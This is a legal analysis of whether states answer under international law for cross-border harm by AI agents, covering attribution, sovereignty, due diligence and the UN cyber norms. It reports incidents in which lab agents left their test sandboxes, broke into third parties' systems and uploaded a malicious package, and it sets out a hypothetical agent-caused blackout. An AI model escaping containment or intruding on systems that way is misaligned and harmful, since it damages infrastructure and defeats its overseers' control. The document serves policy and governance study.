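For the last kind, Boutin considers treating the machine as an agent of the state under Article 8, with Article 7 covering cases where it exceeds its authority. She dislikes the idea because it supports the view that machines have moral agency or legal personality. Verfassungsblog overstates her position by interpreting her as absolving the state in this situation, since she offers the Article 8 route and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility.

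According to Verfassungsblog, Paola Gaeta thinks that even a fully autonomous system's conduct is attributable to the state because a state official deployed it. In the same account, Jaemin Lee considers the question unsettled until lawyers decide what kind of thing an AI system is. Lee also suggests that the words "organ" and "entity" in the Commission's articles could cover such a system.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches Gaeta's result with an example. Villagers fleeing an attack approach a base with an automatic defence system at night, carrying machetes. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they mistakenly confirm it, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without confirmation. Pacholska thinks the state is responsible in the autonomous version,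 because the commander's decision to use such a system was wrongful. In the version with the sentries, the state may have broken no rule if the mistake was honest and reasonable. The gap in responsibility therefore comes from the rules on breach, and would exist without AI.

She worries that this is unfair to a commander who used a properly tested system that then malfunctioned. She proposes changing the law to treat fully autonomous weapons as state agents, much like state organs, but only for the purposes of responsibility. Verfassungsblog agrees that this is not yet law and objects that nobody has found a legal basis for it, except that no rule forbids it.

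Article 8 fits a model poorly, whatever one thinks about machine agency. Its wording covers a "person or group of persons", but the larger problem is practical. If courts treated an agent as a person and applied the effective-control test, B would have to show that A's officials controlled the specific operation against the distributor. If the action was unintended, no official controlled it, so B would be worse off than if it had called the agent a tool. Pacholska's version avoids this problem because a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they disobey.

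When Boutin and Pacholska wrote, fully autonomous systems were hypothetical. Pacholska defined them as weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and that nobody could stop in mid-attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face meet part of this description, since they left the framework of their test. But people had started the test, reduced the safeguards and left a route to the internet, and the company could still shut the models down. These human decisions are close enough to the harm that a state agency in the same position could not plausibly deny that human conduct was involved.

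### Does causation belong in the test?

Verfassungsblog calls Boutin's reliance on causation a fundamental error. Pacholska likewise writes that state responsibility does not rest on causation, and that attribution follows only from a legal rule. The Commission's commentary partly supports them, since it bases attribution on legal criteria and not on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". For example, an official's act is attributed to the state because of the official's position, regardless of what the act causes.

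Under that statement, causation is not enough for attribution, but it can still matter elsewhere in the claim. Suppose the act attributable to A is an official's decision to start the test. Starting a test in A does not in itself interfere with B's power supply, so B has to connect the decision to the outage, and that connection looks very much like causation. Marques treats it as part of the question of breach and would ask whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of deploying the system. He argues that a state cannot call predictable behaviour an accident if it skipped testing, safeguards or supervision.

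This seems the best way to settle the disagreement. Whether an act is the state's does not depend on causation, but causation often helps show whether the act broke a rule, and it matters again when a court works out what reparation the state owes. Boutin's concern about a weak link between people and machines still applies, but to breach rather than attribution.

### Sovereignty and the British objection

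To analyze breach, we assume that a state agency in A ran the agent. Otherwise, B could complain only about a failure of due diligence by A.

The most promising obligation for B to invoke is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, describes two ways to breach it: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over its inherently governmental functions. Supplying electricity is not necessarily a governmental function, so B would argue that its territorial integrity was infringed. B can make this argument even though the distributor is a private company, because the equipment is in B.

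States and experts disagree about how much harm B must show. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) explains that most of the Tallinn experts would not count spying as a violation unless it had harmful effects in the target state. It sides with the African Union, which rejects that requirement, and argues that the traditional rule never had it. The outage in B would probably pass either test, since the agent disabled equipment there. The disagreement would matter much more if a state had carried out an intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal, because reading files without doing damage might be a violation in the African Union's view but lawful in the view of most of the Tallinn experts.

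The United Kingdom denies that international law has a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted sovereignty as a fundamental principle but said the government saw no specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On that view, a state can enter a foreign network without permission and without breaking international law, as long as it does not coerce anyone or use force.

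States have an obvious interest in taking such positions. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a rule of sovereignty protects a state from foreign intrusions, but rejecting or limiting the rule leaves the state freer to conduct its own. The British view would also be convenient for the AI Security Institute if one of its agents got into a foreign system. Many of the governments that have published a position do treat sovereignty as a rule. But *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published one, out of 193 UN members, so there is still much room to argue about what customary international law requires.

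If the rule exists, a state can probably break it by accident. The Commission generally treats intent as irrelevant unless the particular obligation requires it, and the duty to respect sovereignty has no settled intent requirement. State practice outside cyberspace supports this view. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed that the trespass alone had violated its sovereignty, though nobody thought the crash was deliberate. The two countries settled, so no court ruled on the claim. Pakistan likewise protested at a violation of its airspace after the Indian missile incident. EJIL: Talk! nevertheless treats the role of intent in the duty to respect sovereignty as an open question for AI, and a government defending itself could argue that satellites and missiles physically cross a border, whereas an agent only sends data.

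### Intervention and force

The ban on intervention protects matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system and economic policy. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ described coercion as the essence of prohibited intervention. It treated support for armed bands as intervention when a state gave it "with a view to the coercion of another State". An agent that disables a grid while looking for a way to finish a test is not trying to coerce B's government, and neither are the people who started the agent.

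Some governments understand coercion more broadly. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then the British attorney general, gave covert operations that coercively cut off essential energy supplies as an example of unlawful intervention. Her example would cover a deliberate blackout even if the attacker made no demands, but it is much harder to extend to a blackout that nobody in A knew about until it was over. A state is least likely to break this rule, of the three, by accident.

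The UN Charter also prohibits the threat or use of force. Marques finds that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its consequences, such as death, injury, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. He adds that states taking this position rarely require proof that the harm was specifically intended. On this reading, a state could use force by accident if the effects were serious enough and reasonably foreseeable. His example is Stuxnet, malware built to damage particular industrial equipment, which then spread well beyond it.

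The ICJ's decisions give this argument less support than Marques suggests. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court used the phrase "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. It did not settle whether a state can attack by mistake. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States relied partly on mine damage to a ship. The Court noted that the mine had not been shown to have been laid specifically to harm that ship or other American vessels. A mine, like an AI agent, causes harm without a person choosing the victim at the time. The case concerned armed attack, a higher threshold than force, so it does not rule out Marques's view, but A's lawyers could cite it.

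B would also struggle to show that the outage was large enough to be a use of force. In December 2015 hackers deliberately cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and governments did not generally call it a use of force. When A's own agency ran the agent, the act is A's. But if A shares the British view of sovereignty, B would still have to persuade other governments that an accidental nine-hour blackout was either coercion or force.

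## The home state's duty to prevent and stop harm

Even if State B cannot show that the outage was State A's act, it can complain about what A's own officials failed to do. It would invoke *due diligence*, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm from its territory to other states. Officials are organs of A, so their failure to act is A's failure, whoever or whatever controlled the agent. Japan's official position, one of about two dozen reproduced in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, is that a victim can invoke the responsibility of the state where an operation originated even if it cannot attribute the operation to any state.

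In the Tehran embassy case, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from the militants' first attack, even though that attack was not Iran's own act. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a page from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Iran was responsible because it knew of the harm and had the capacity to act.

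### From a smelter to the climate

The closest precedent for harm caused by an AI lab involves a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. A private company ran it lawfully, but its fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury in another state. Although Canada did not operate the smelter, the tribunal held it responsible for making the company comply, and set operating rules for the plant. Kenny (2023) notes that the United States and Canada set up the arbitration by treaty for this one dispute. That makes it a weaker precedent for general law than its fame suggests.

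Albania's liability in *Corfu Channel* (1949) depended on whether its government knew about mines in its waters that had badly damaged British warships in 1946 and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ never established who laid the mines. It found that Albania, which kept a close watch on the channel, must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The Court refused to infer knowledge from control of the territory alone, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because a victim can rarely collect proof inside another country. B would have the same difficulty obtaining files from A's ministries.

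In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The ICJ held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. The state must both pass laws and enforce them against private operators. Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in time, but Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had broken its duty to prevent pollution.

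The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change goes furthest on private companies. The Court found that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm also covers the climate system, and it described the standard of diligence as stringent. It explained that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters even if their conduct is not attributed to the state. If the same reasoning applied to AI, B could base its whole claim on gaps in A's regulation.

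Whether it does apply is unsettled. Penelope Ridings, who is leading the International Law Commission's new study of due diligence, asked in a 2026 lecture for Cambridge University's international law centre, LCIL, whether the Court had opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. The alternative is that due diligence remains a standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation. B would much prefer a general duty, since no treaty on transboundary pollution covers power cuts caused by software.

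### Effort, success and timing

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which a state breaches only if it does not make a proper effort. By contrast, a state that promises to destroy its chemical weapons by a certain date has an obligation of result and is in breach if any remain. In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ added that a state which made no effort cannot excuse itself by showing that an effort would have failed. State A could not defend its inaction by arguing that the agent was too fast for anyone to stop.

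The distinction is less neat when the rule names a particular step. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, told fellow members of the International Law Commission that where a rule specifies the conduct, performing it becomes the result. If A must notify B and does not, its good intentions are irrelevant. Environmental law already requires such a step. In 2015, the ICJ held that Costa Rica should have assessed the risk before building a road beside the San Juan River, even though Nicaragua could not prove significant harm.

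Governments disagree more about timing. A duty to *stop* harm begins when a state learns of an operation in progress, while a duty to *prevent* it begins earlier, when the harm is only foreseeable. New Zealand thinks any binding duty should require only reasonable steps to end an activity the state actually knows about. Canada would extend the duty to harm that is about to happen. Ireland accepts a preventive element where a state knows of an identifiable risk that someone in its jurisdiction intends to carry out harmful cyber activities. That wording fits a criminal gang better than a lab that intends no harm. Norway sees no legal basis for a general duty to prevent cyber operations, and CCDCOE agrees in its analysis. Austria, Czechia, Ireland and Norway say that states need not monitor everything on their networks.

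The most developed rules on prevention are the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. Testing an AI agent with its safeguards off fits that description fairly well. Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent that harm or at least reduce the risk. Other articles require it to authorise such activities in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify states that may be harmed.

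But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. In its commentary, the Commission interprets this to mean that the activity itself must have a physical quality, as a dam or a chemical plant does. A blackout is physical, but the test that led to it consisted of software sending data. Costa Rica argues that the customary duty underlying the articles now covers non-physical harm, including harm through computer networks, but few other governments have said so as plainly.

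### The outage, before and after a warning

On the usual account, B must establish a link to A's territory, A's knowledge, sufficiently serious harm, A's capacity to act, and A's failure to take reasonable measures.

The territorial requirement is clearly met for A, since the lab runs the model there. The harm is probably serious enough too. Denmark requires more than inconvenience or minor disruption, and Czechia would count damage to how critical infrastructure functions, even if nothing is physically broken. Cutting power to 300,000 households for nine hours should meet both tests. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal might not, since it seems to have done little harm.

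Until B warns them, A's officials do not know that an agent has left its sandbox, so they cannot act to stop it. At that stage, B could complain only that they should have foreseen the danger and regulated the lab. That claim depends on a duty of prevention that many governments do not accept.

Variant 1, in which B warns A while the agent is still active and nobody acts, is a much stronger case. In a very similar example published by Austria, hackers in one state encrypt the files of another state's foreign ministry. The victim traces the hackers and notifies the first state, which refuses to investigate. Austria considers the refusal a breach even though the victim cannot attribute the attack. Replacing the hackers with an AI agent would change little, because the fault lies in ignoring the warning.

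At that point reasonable measures would be simple. A could telephone the lab, have it shut the agent down, make it keep the logs, and report back to B. Austria regards informing the injured state as the minimum, and Switzerland would also require help with intercepting and tracing the incident. Italy thinks the state of origin should share relevant information but finds no general obligation to do so. A state cannot rely on gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of international law, so it would be a poor defence for A to say that its law gives officials no power to switch off a company's model.

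Variant 1 is weak in practice because B has to warn the right country in time. B's engineers know only an address in C. Even Hugging Face, which caught the agents intruding on its systems, did not know whose they were while they were active. The agent may also have finished with the distributor within minutes, though a warning could still protect the next distributor.

C is therefore the first state that B can usefully warn. Several of the governments that accept the duty, including Czechia, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, apply it to operations passing through a territory as well as those starting there. Norway adds that the duty applies whether the attacker is in the territory or using a server there remotely. The Netherlands gives the example of asking another country to shut down the servers used in an attack, whether or not any state is responsible for the attack. C did nothing wrong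 before it heard from B, since nobody expects a government to know what every rented server is doing. Once B has told it, C should at least contact the hosting company.

UNIDIR lists the role of transit states as an open question. One concern is that even an ordinary email may cross several countries, and nobody wants to make each of them responsible for inspecting it. But a server that an agent has taken over differs from a cable that carried its traffic, because someone can identify the server and disconnect it. A state's capacity is a more serious limit on the duty. The African Union and Poland both adjust the duty to a state's technical means, so C may be excused for responding slowly if it has few specialists. A could hardly make the same argument, since it is home to a leading AI lab.

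### When a government knows what a model is doing

The lab's knowledge does not count as A's. The weeks between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare intrusion and its email to Australia count against the United States only if American officials also knew. A government can learn of an incident from the victim, its own security services, the press or the lab. Reporting laws matter here because they require companies to tell governments about incidents, though they may not do so reliably. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the EU's law covered the Hugging Face incident but may miss future ones.

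Lawyers also recognise *constructive knowledge*, or what a state should have known. Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland accept it, while New Zealand would require actual knowledge. Norway asks whether a state would have become aware in the normal course of events, which is more likely with familiar, easily detected malware than with something new. By that test, it would be harder to show that a state should have known about an AI agent that devised its own way out of a sandbox.

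A rule based only on actual knowledge would give governments a reason not to look for dangers. If A's safety institute tested the model and found that it could escape from sandboxes, A would know of the danger, while a state without an institute could claim ignorance. A constructive knowledge standard, which also covers what a state should have known, reduces this advantage. Oyarzábal argues that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know, and Austria expects every government to have some minimum capacity to detect and deal with cyber activity. Neither says how much a government should know about experiments inside a private company.

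A home state that knows an agent is attacking a power distributor has a duty to stop the attack. General knowledge that agents sometimes escape matters for the state's duty to prevent harm, and that knowledge grew considerably in 2026. In June a government could still have argued that no one had publicly reported a lab's agents breaking into third parties' systems during a test. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such cases in July, Meta in August and Google in September. In October, EJIL: Talk! listed several of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and warned that similar ones might soon affect relations between states. After that, a home state could not plausibly call another intrusion unforeseeable.

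A lawsuit may supply more evidence about the companies. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a non-profit sued OpenAI in California over the July attack. The suit alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. This is still unproven and concerns the company's knowledge rather than the state's, but documents disclosed in court could also put officials on notice.

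It is harder to say that a blackout was foreseeable, since none of the known incidents interrupted an essential service. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, risk combines the probability of harm with its scale, so a state need not foresee the exact accident. The incidents therefore probably justify requiring better containment and monitoring during tests, but they would give much less support to a claim that A should have banned the tests.

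### Does the duty bind in cyberspace?

The UN group of experts included due diligence among its eleven non-binding norms in 2015. Under norm 13(c), a state that knows what is happening should not let anyone use its territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" through information and communications technologies. In 2021 the experts explained that a state that is aware of such an act, or "is notified in good faith" of one, should take feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it.

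Many governments believe that a binding rule exists alongside the norm. The table sorts the positions in CCDCOE's collection.

| View of a binding duty in cyberspace | Governments |
|---|---|
| Accept it | Austria, Costa Rica, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland; the African Union, collectively |
| Support it in softer language ("should") | Australia, Poland |
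| Undecided | Canada, Singapore |
| Doubt or deny it | Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |

China's position is hard to classify. It uses mandatory language, saying that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine national security or interests, but this covers much more than violations of legal rights. In a 2026 paper summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu found that most NATO allies consider the duty binding, while Britain and the United States hold that it is not yet binding in cyberspace.

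Supporters of this duty argue from sovereignty that a state with the exclusive right to control what happens on its territory must also answer for letting others do harm from there. Estonia adds that victims would otherwise be defenceless whenever they could not establish who was responsible for an attack. *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) instead describes a patchwork of protective obligations from different parts of international law, so its case does not depend on one general rule.

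Kenny makes the fullest case against a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. In his reading, the ICJ has never applied due diligence as a free-standing duty. The *Corfu Channel* case concerned mines that interfered with Britain's right of innocent passage, and *Pulp Mills* rested on a river treaty and customary environmental law. In the Bosnian genocide case, the Court warned that the duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another. Kenny argues that due diligence can apply to cyberspace only through a rule that states have made for cyberspace, and that states chose a voluntary norm instead. In 2021, a UN working group open to all member states could not agree even on non-binding language about due diligence.

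He also finds no known case of a state cleaning up its networks because it thought international law required it. The British and American governments likewise say the state practice needed for a customary rule is missing. Kenny particularly criticizes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which presented the duty as existing law in 2017. Two years earlier, the manual's director, Michael Schmitt, had written about states' opposition to the duty.

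The lack of practice is the best of these arguments, but the argument from the UN norms is weaker than Kenny suggests. Canada, which is itself undecided, says that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding custom on the same subject. Published views have also shifted since Kenny wrote. The African Union, with 55 members, adopted its position in January 2024, and Austria and Czechia published theirs later that year. Further negotiation has not settled the matter. Digital Watch recorded that the EU, Switzerland and Canada complained in July 2025 that the next UN working group's draft neglected due diligence.

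AI weakens Israel's objection the most. Israel argues that in environmental law the state usually controls or at least oversees the source of harm, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. An AI lab is private, but it is a known company with an address, and a regulator can inspect its continuing activity. In that respect it is more like the power plant than an anonymous hacker. This comparison does not extend to a stranger running a downloaded model at home.

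For cases like those of 2026, the American view matters more than the number of governments on each side, because all four labs were American. The United States denies that there is enough state practice to show a general duty. In the same statement, however, it says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. It does not explain whether "must" means a legal obligation. Still, if A takes the American position, B can quote that passage in variant 1, though the passage would be of little use to B before the warning.

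The International Law Commission may eventually clarify some of this. It added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and discussed Ridings's first report in July 2026. Ridings has asked governments for examples of their practice, which is the evidence Kenny finds lacking.

### Can an accident be a "wrongful act"?

Norm 13(c) poses another problem for B because, as a rule, only states can commit internationally wrongful acts. If a private lab loses control of an agent and no state is responsible for what the agent does, A can argue that nobody used its territory for such an act, so the norm does not apply.

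Under this reading, the norm would cover little, since it would exclude ordinary criminal hackers as well. The 2021 report says that a state should not permit a "non-State actor" to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory, so "internationally wrongful acts" was evidently meant to include private conduct. The Tallinn Manual likewise applies the binding duty to private operations if they have serious adverse consequences for another state. The *Corfu Channel* formula avoids part of the problem by referring to acts contrary to other states' rights.

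B must still identify the right that the outage infringed. Its sovereignty over its territory is the obvious candidate, but a government that shares the British view of sovereignty would deny that an intrusion alone violates any rule. The lack of intent gives A another argument, but a weak one, because Albania was responsible for failing to warn about the mines whether or not it intended the explosions.

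Costa Rica's position offers B a way around the problem. Besides the duty from *Corfu Channel*, Costa Rica recognises a duty to prevent significant transboundary harm "whether or not the activity causing the harm is lawful". Norway similarly applies due diligence to the risk of transboundary harm from hazardous activities, whatever their nature. A lab's accident fits these formulations easily, but they have the least support from other governments in the cyber context.

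### What Talita Dias would ask of a regulator

Talita Dias, who leads international policy at the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies the duty to AI agents. She writes in her Just Security article on governing them that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as states, whether the agent malfunctioned or someone misused it. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, Partnership on AI's page for her longer policy brief, also says that governments must prevent cross-border harm when they regulate agents.

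Dias recommends that governments and companies ensure rigorous testing before and after release, systems for detecting failures, limits on what an agent can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. She presents these as good governance and does not claim that a state breaches international law by omitting any one of them. A's regulator would apply them by checking a lab's sandbox before the lab switches off a model's safeguards, and by making sure that someone is watching the agent and can stop it.

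The labs' responses to the incidents of 2026 suggest that such measures are feasible with existing technology. OpenAI installed better monitoring, and Anthropic took its internal evaluations off the live internet. A government that requires similar precautions would need legal power to make a lab stop a test and inspectors who understand the systems.

Dias acknowledges that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. She wrote before the break-ins of 2026, and her caveat is now weaker for the kinds of intrusion that labs have already reported, though it remains important for new kinds of failure. If A had enforced sensible rules and the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, A would have met its duty, and B would have no claim for a breach of due diligence, however serious the outage.

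## What the UN norms ask of states in an incident

Even if State A has met its duty of due diligence, State B still has a damaged power grid and no access to the lab's logs. Several of the eleven UN norms cover what governments should do for one another in that situation.

### Where the norms came from

The norms are usually cited as 13(a) to 13(k) because they appear in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The experts came from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and adopted the text by consensus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got its preferred norms on critical infrastructure and requests for assistance into the report. The labs behind the 2026 incidents are based in the United States, so it would be awkward for the US government to dismiss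 these norms.

In 2021, after the General Assembly had endorsed the norms, a new group of experts from 25 states added several paragraphs of guidance on each one. Most of the practical detail comes from that guidance.

A norm gives B no legal claim, but it can make cooperation easier because A's officials can help B without first settling whether A did anything wrong. The 2015 experts accepted that some states, especially developing countries, might need more capacity before they could follow the norms.

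Seven of the norms matter most here. The other four concern general cooperation, the use of a state's territory, human rights, and emergency response teams.

| Norm | What states should do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| 13(b) | Weigh all relevant information about an incident | None |
| 13(d) | Cooperate against crime and terrorism online | "terrorist and criminal use" |
| 13(f) | Refrain from damaging or impairing critical infrastructure | "knowingly support", "intentionally" |
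| 13(g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | "appropriate measures" |
| 13(h) | Answer requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack | "appropriate requests", "malicious" |
| 13(i) | Protect supply chains and limit the spread of hacking tools | "reasonable steps", "malicious" |
| 13(j) | Encourage the reporting of security flaws and share remedies | "responsible reporting" |

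### Before B blames anyone

Under norm 13(b), B should look at the whole incident before deciding who caused it. The 2021 United Nations guidance lists the factors to consider, including the technical evidence, the incident's scale and impact, its wider context, and the results of talks with the other states concerned. B has only an address in C, so it should ask C for the server's records before commenting publicly on C.

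Hugging Face at first suspected misuse. A government that made the same mistake might accuse a hostile intelligence service of an attack that nobody ordered. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Côte d'Ivoire urged states to establish the facts rigorously and avoid premature accusations.

The guidance also suggests assessing whether an incident could happen again. This is urgent with an AI agent because the lab may be running many copies of the same model, and another copy may get out the same way.

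Norm 13(d) is useful to B only if there was a crime. The guidance describes it as dealing with criminals and terrorists, and encourages states to set up procedures for handling online evidence and to help foreign investigators promptly. The norm clearly applies if a criminal customer directed the agent at the distributor, but if nobody did, A's prosecutors could reply that they have no crime to investigate.

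### Damage to critical infrastructure

Norm 13(f) seems the closest match for the outage, but it applies only to activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports and that violates its obligations under international law. State A did not run the agent, and merely licensing a lab is not support for a break-in.

The norm is more relevant if a government agency ran the agent. It covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use, and it is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to "impairs". Even if it does not, B must still show that the agency breached international law, which again raises the dispute over sovereignty.

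The 2021 guidance gives B a better argument. It encourages states to put their own cyber activities under comprehensive review and oversight if those activities *may* affect another country's critical infrastructure. A test that could go wrong fits that description. Before an agency gives agents internet access, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in July 2026, someone outside the test team could check the targets and the means of stopping the agents.

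Norm 13(g) applies to B, which should protect its own infrastructure and be able to restore service. The norm covers threats of any kind, so it applies whether or not the agent's action was intended. In talks, A might well ask why the distributor's control equipment was reachable from the internet. But the norms do not entitle A to refuse help because B's defences were poor.

### Supply chains and security flaws

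Norm 13(i) is meant to give people confidence in the software and equipment they use. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI undermined that confidence.

The 2021 experts suggested requiring suppliers to build safety and security into products throughout their life, and considering independent certification. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which all member states could help negotiate, adds that governments should encourage putting product security ahead of speed to market. Both recommendations could apply to AI models as easily as to routers.

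Under the norm, states should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. A general-purpose model does not fit that label well, and the 2025 report describes technologies as neutral in themselves. B would have a stronger case if someone had adapted the model for hacking and released it for anyone to download. Even then, a state need only "seek to prevent" the spread, and it can do little once people have copies.

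Norm 13(j) may be the most useful of these norms after an accident. If the agent got into the distributor's control system through a previously unknown flaw, every other distributor with the same equipment is exposed until the manufacturer fixes it, and the lab's logs may contain the only description of the flaw. Under the norm, A should encourage the lab to report the flaw and should share any remedy, whether or not anyone intended the outage.

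The guidance also suggests legal protection for security researchers. Many governments would hesitate to extend it to a lab whose agent found a flaw by breaking into a real power company, because such a lab is not an ordinary researcher. Without some protection, though, the lab's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

### Does "malicious" cover an accident?

Under norm 13(h), states should respond when another state asks for help because its critical infrastructure is subject to malicious acts, or asks them to curb malicious activity coming from their own territory. State A could argue that the norm doesn't apply, because malice requires intent to harm and nobody at the lab intended any.

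The text gives A some support. In 2015 the experts described the threat as coming from states, criminals and terrorists with "differing motives", and an agent looking for a way to finish its test does not fit that list. Another reason to read the norm narrowly is that it would cover far more than the experts had in mind if every software failure counted. For example, it would cover the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide in July 2024, which few people would call a malicious act.

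However, an agent's break-in is very different from a faulty update. The agent searches for a weakness, uses credentials it has no right to use, and takes control of someone else's machine. The norm refers to malicious *acts*, and security teams ordinarily call these acts malicious, whoever or whatever performs them. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that existing norms can deal with AI when they focus on behaviour and intent. In an unintended break-in, the behaviour looks like an attack but the intent is missing.

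The purpose of the norm also favours B. According to the 2021 guidance, help from the state of origin can limit the damage, prevent misunderstandings and reduce the risk of escalation. These benefits may be even greater after an accident, since A can explain that nobody meant to attack B. When B asks for help, it cannot know what the people at the other end intended. If it had to prove malice first, the norm would be useless in most emergencies, including those caused by criminals.

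At least one government has interpreted the UN framework as covering accidents. In July 2026 Tonga asked states to protect undersea cables and other critical infrastructure from both intentional and unintentional damage, as a shared responsibility under the framework. The source for its statement is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Talita Dias's article for Just Security also treats agents that act online as subject to the norms, though it does not discuss the word "malicious".

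B therefore has the better argument on norm 13(h), partly because following the norm would be so small a burden for A. A can answer a request without admitting fault or committing to pay for anything. The argument does not apply to norm 13(f), because the word "intentionally" is much harder to explain away.

### A request from B to A

Suppose the hosting company in C hands over its records, which show that someone or something on the lab's network in A was controlling the server. B can now send A a request under norm 13(h). The 2021 guidance does not lay down a fixed procedure, but it suggests roughly these steps:

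1. *B decides what it needs.* It can ask any friendly country for engineers to help restore power. Tonga got this kind of help from partners in 2025, after ransomware encrypted its national health records. From A, B mainly needs the agent stopped and information about what it did.
2. *B writes the request.* It gives the time of the outage, the addresses involved and the technical evidence, and explains that it has designated the distributor as critical infrastructure. It asks A to get the lab to stop any agent that is still active, keep the logs, and identify the passwords and flaws that the agent used. B can leave gaps where it lacks information, and it should say that it does not know whether anyone intended the outage.
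3. *B sends it to the right people.* A's technical contact can act on the evidence, while the diplomatic contact can deal with the political side. B may also use a regional or bilateral channel that already works.
4. *A acknowledges the request.* If it can help, it says what it will do, by when and on what terms.
5. *A contacts the lab.* States may use private companies to help them respond, and here the lab is the obvious one. A can ask it to cooperate even if no law compels it to.

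A may decline some of B's requests. The norm covers only "appropriate" requests and calls for due regard to sovereignty, so A can refuse to let B's police search the lab. It could also reasonably refuse to hand over the model's weights, which B does not need to restore power. If B wants the logs as evidence for a trial, A may insist that B request them through mutual legal assistance. The guidance does not set a particular result for A to achieve, so A has not fallen short of the norm merely because the agent finished before anyone could stop it.

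But A should not ignore the request or refuse it without considering how it could help. The guidance says that states should offer whatever help is within their capacity and reasonably available, which for almost any government includes telephoning the lab.

### The directory of contacts

B first has to know whom to contact in A. The UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory lists the diplomatic and technical officials whom governments have named for this purpose.

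States agreed in 2022 to create the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory and launched it on May 9, 2024. Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026) counts 92 states with a contact on that day. Digital Watch reported more than 115 by July 2025 (*Opening of the session*, 2025) and over 120 that October (*Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). Roughly 70 UN members had still not named a contact, so B might find no entry for A or C.

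Every six months the UN's disarmament office runs a "ping" test, emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The blackout in B lasted nine hours, so A's contact could pass the test and still be too slow to help. A reply confirms only that someone reads the messages. In March 2025 the UN and interested states ran a fuller, four-day exercise so that officials could practise the diplomatic and technical roles. The 2025 report calls for regular exercises of this kind.

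Some governments doubt that this is enough. According to the United Nations transcript of a July 2026 debate, Argentina argued that the directory's success depends on whether states trust it enough to use it in a real incident. Vanuatu said that small countries also have to staff cybercrime networks, regional arrangements and links between CERTs, often with the same few officials. It asked for guidance on which channel serves which purpose, and said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

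Dominioni reports that some states objected to using the directory for political assessments of other states' conduct, and that there were concerns about adding real-time information sharing or dispute settlement. The 2025 report says that technical requests should be factual and objective. B should therefore put any accusation or demand for compensation in a separate diplomatic note.

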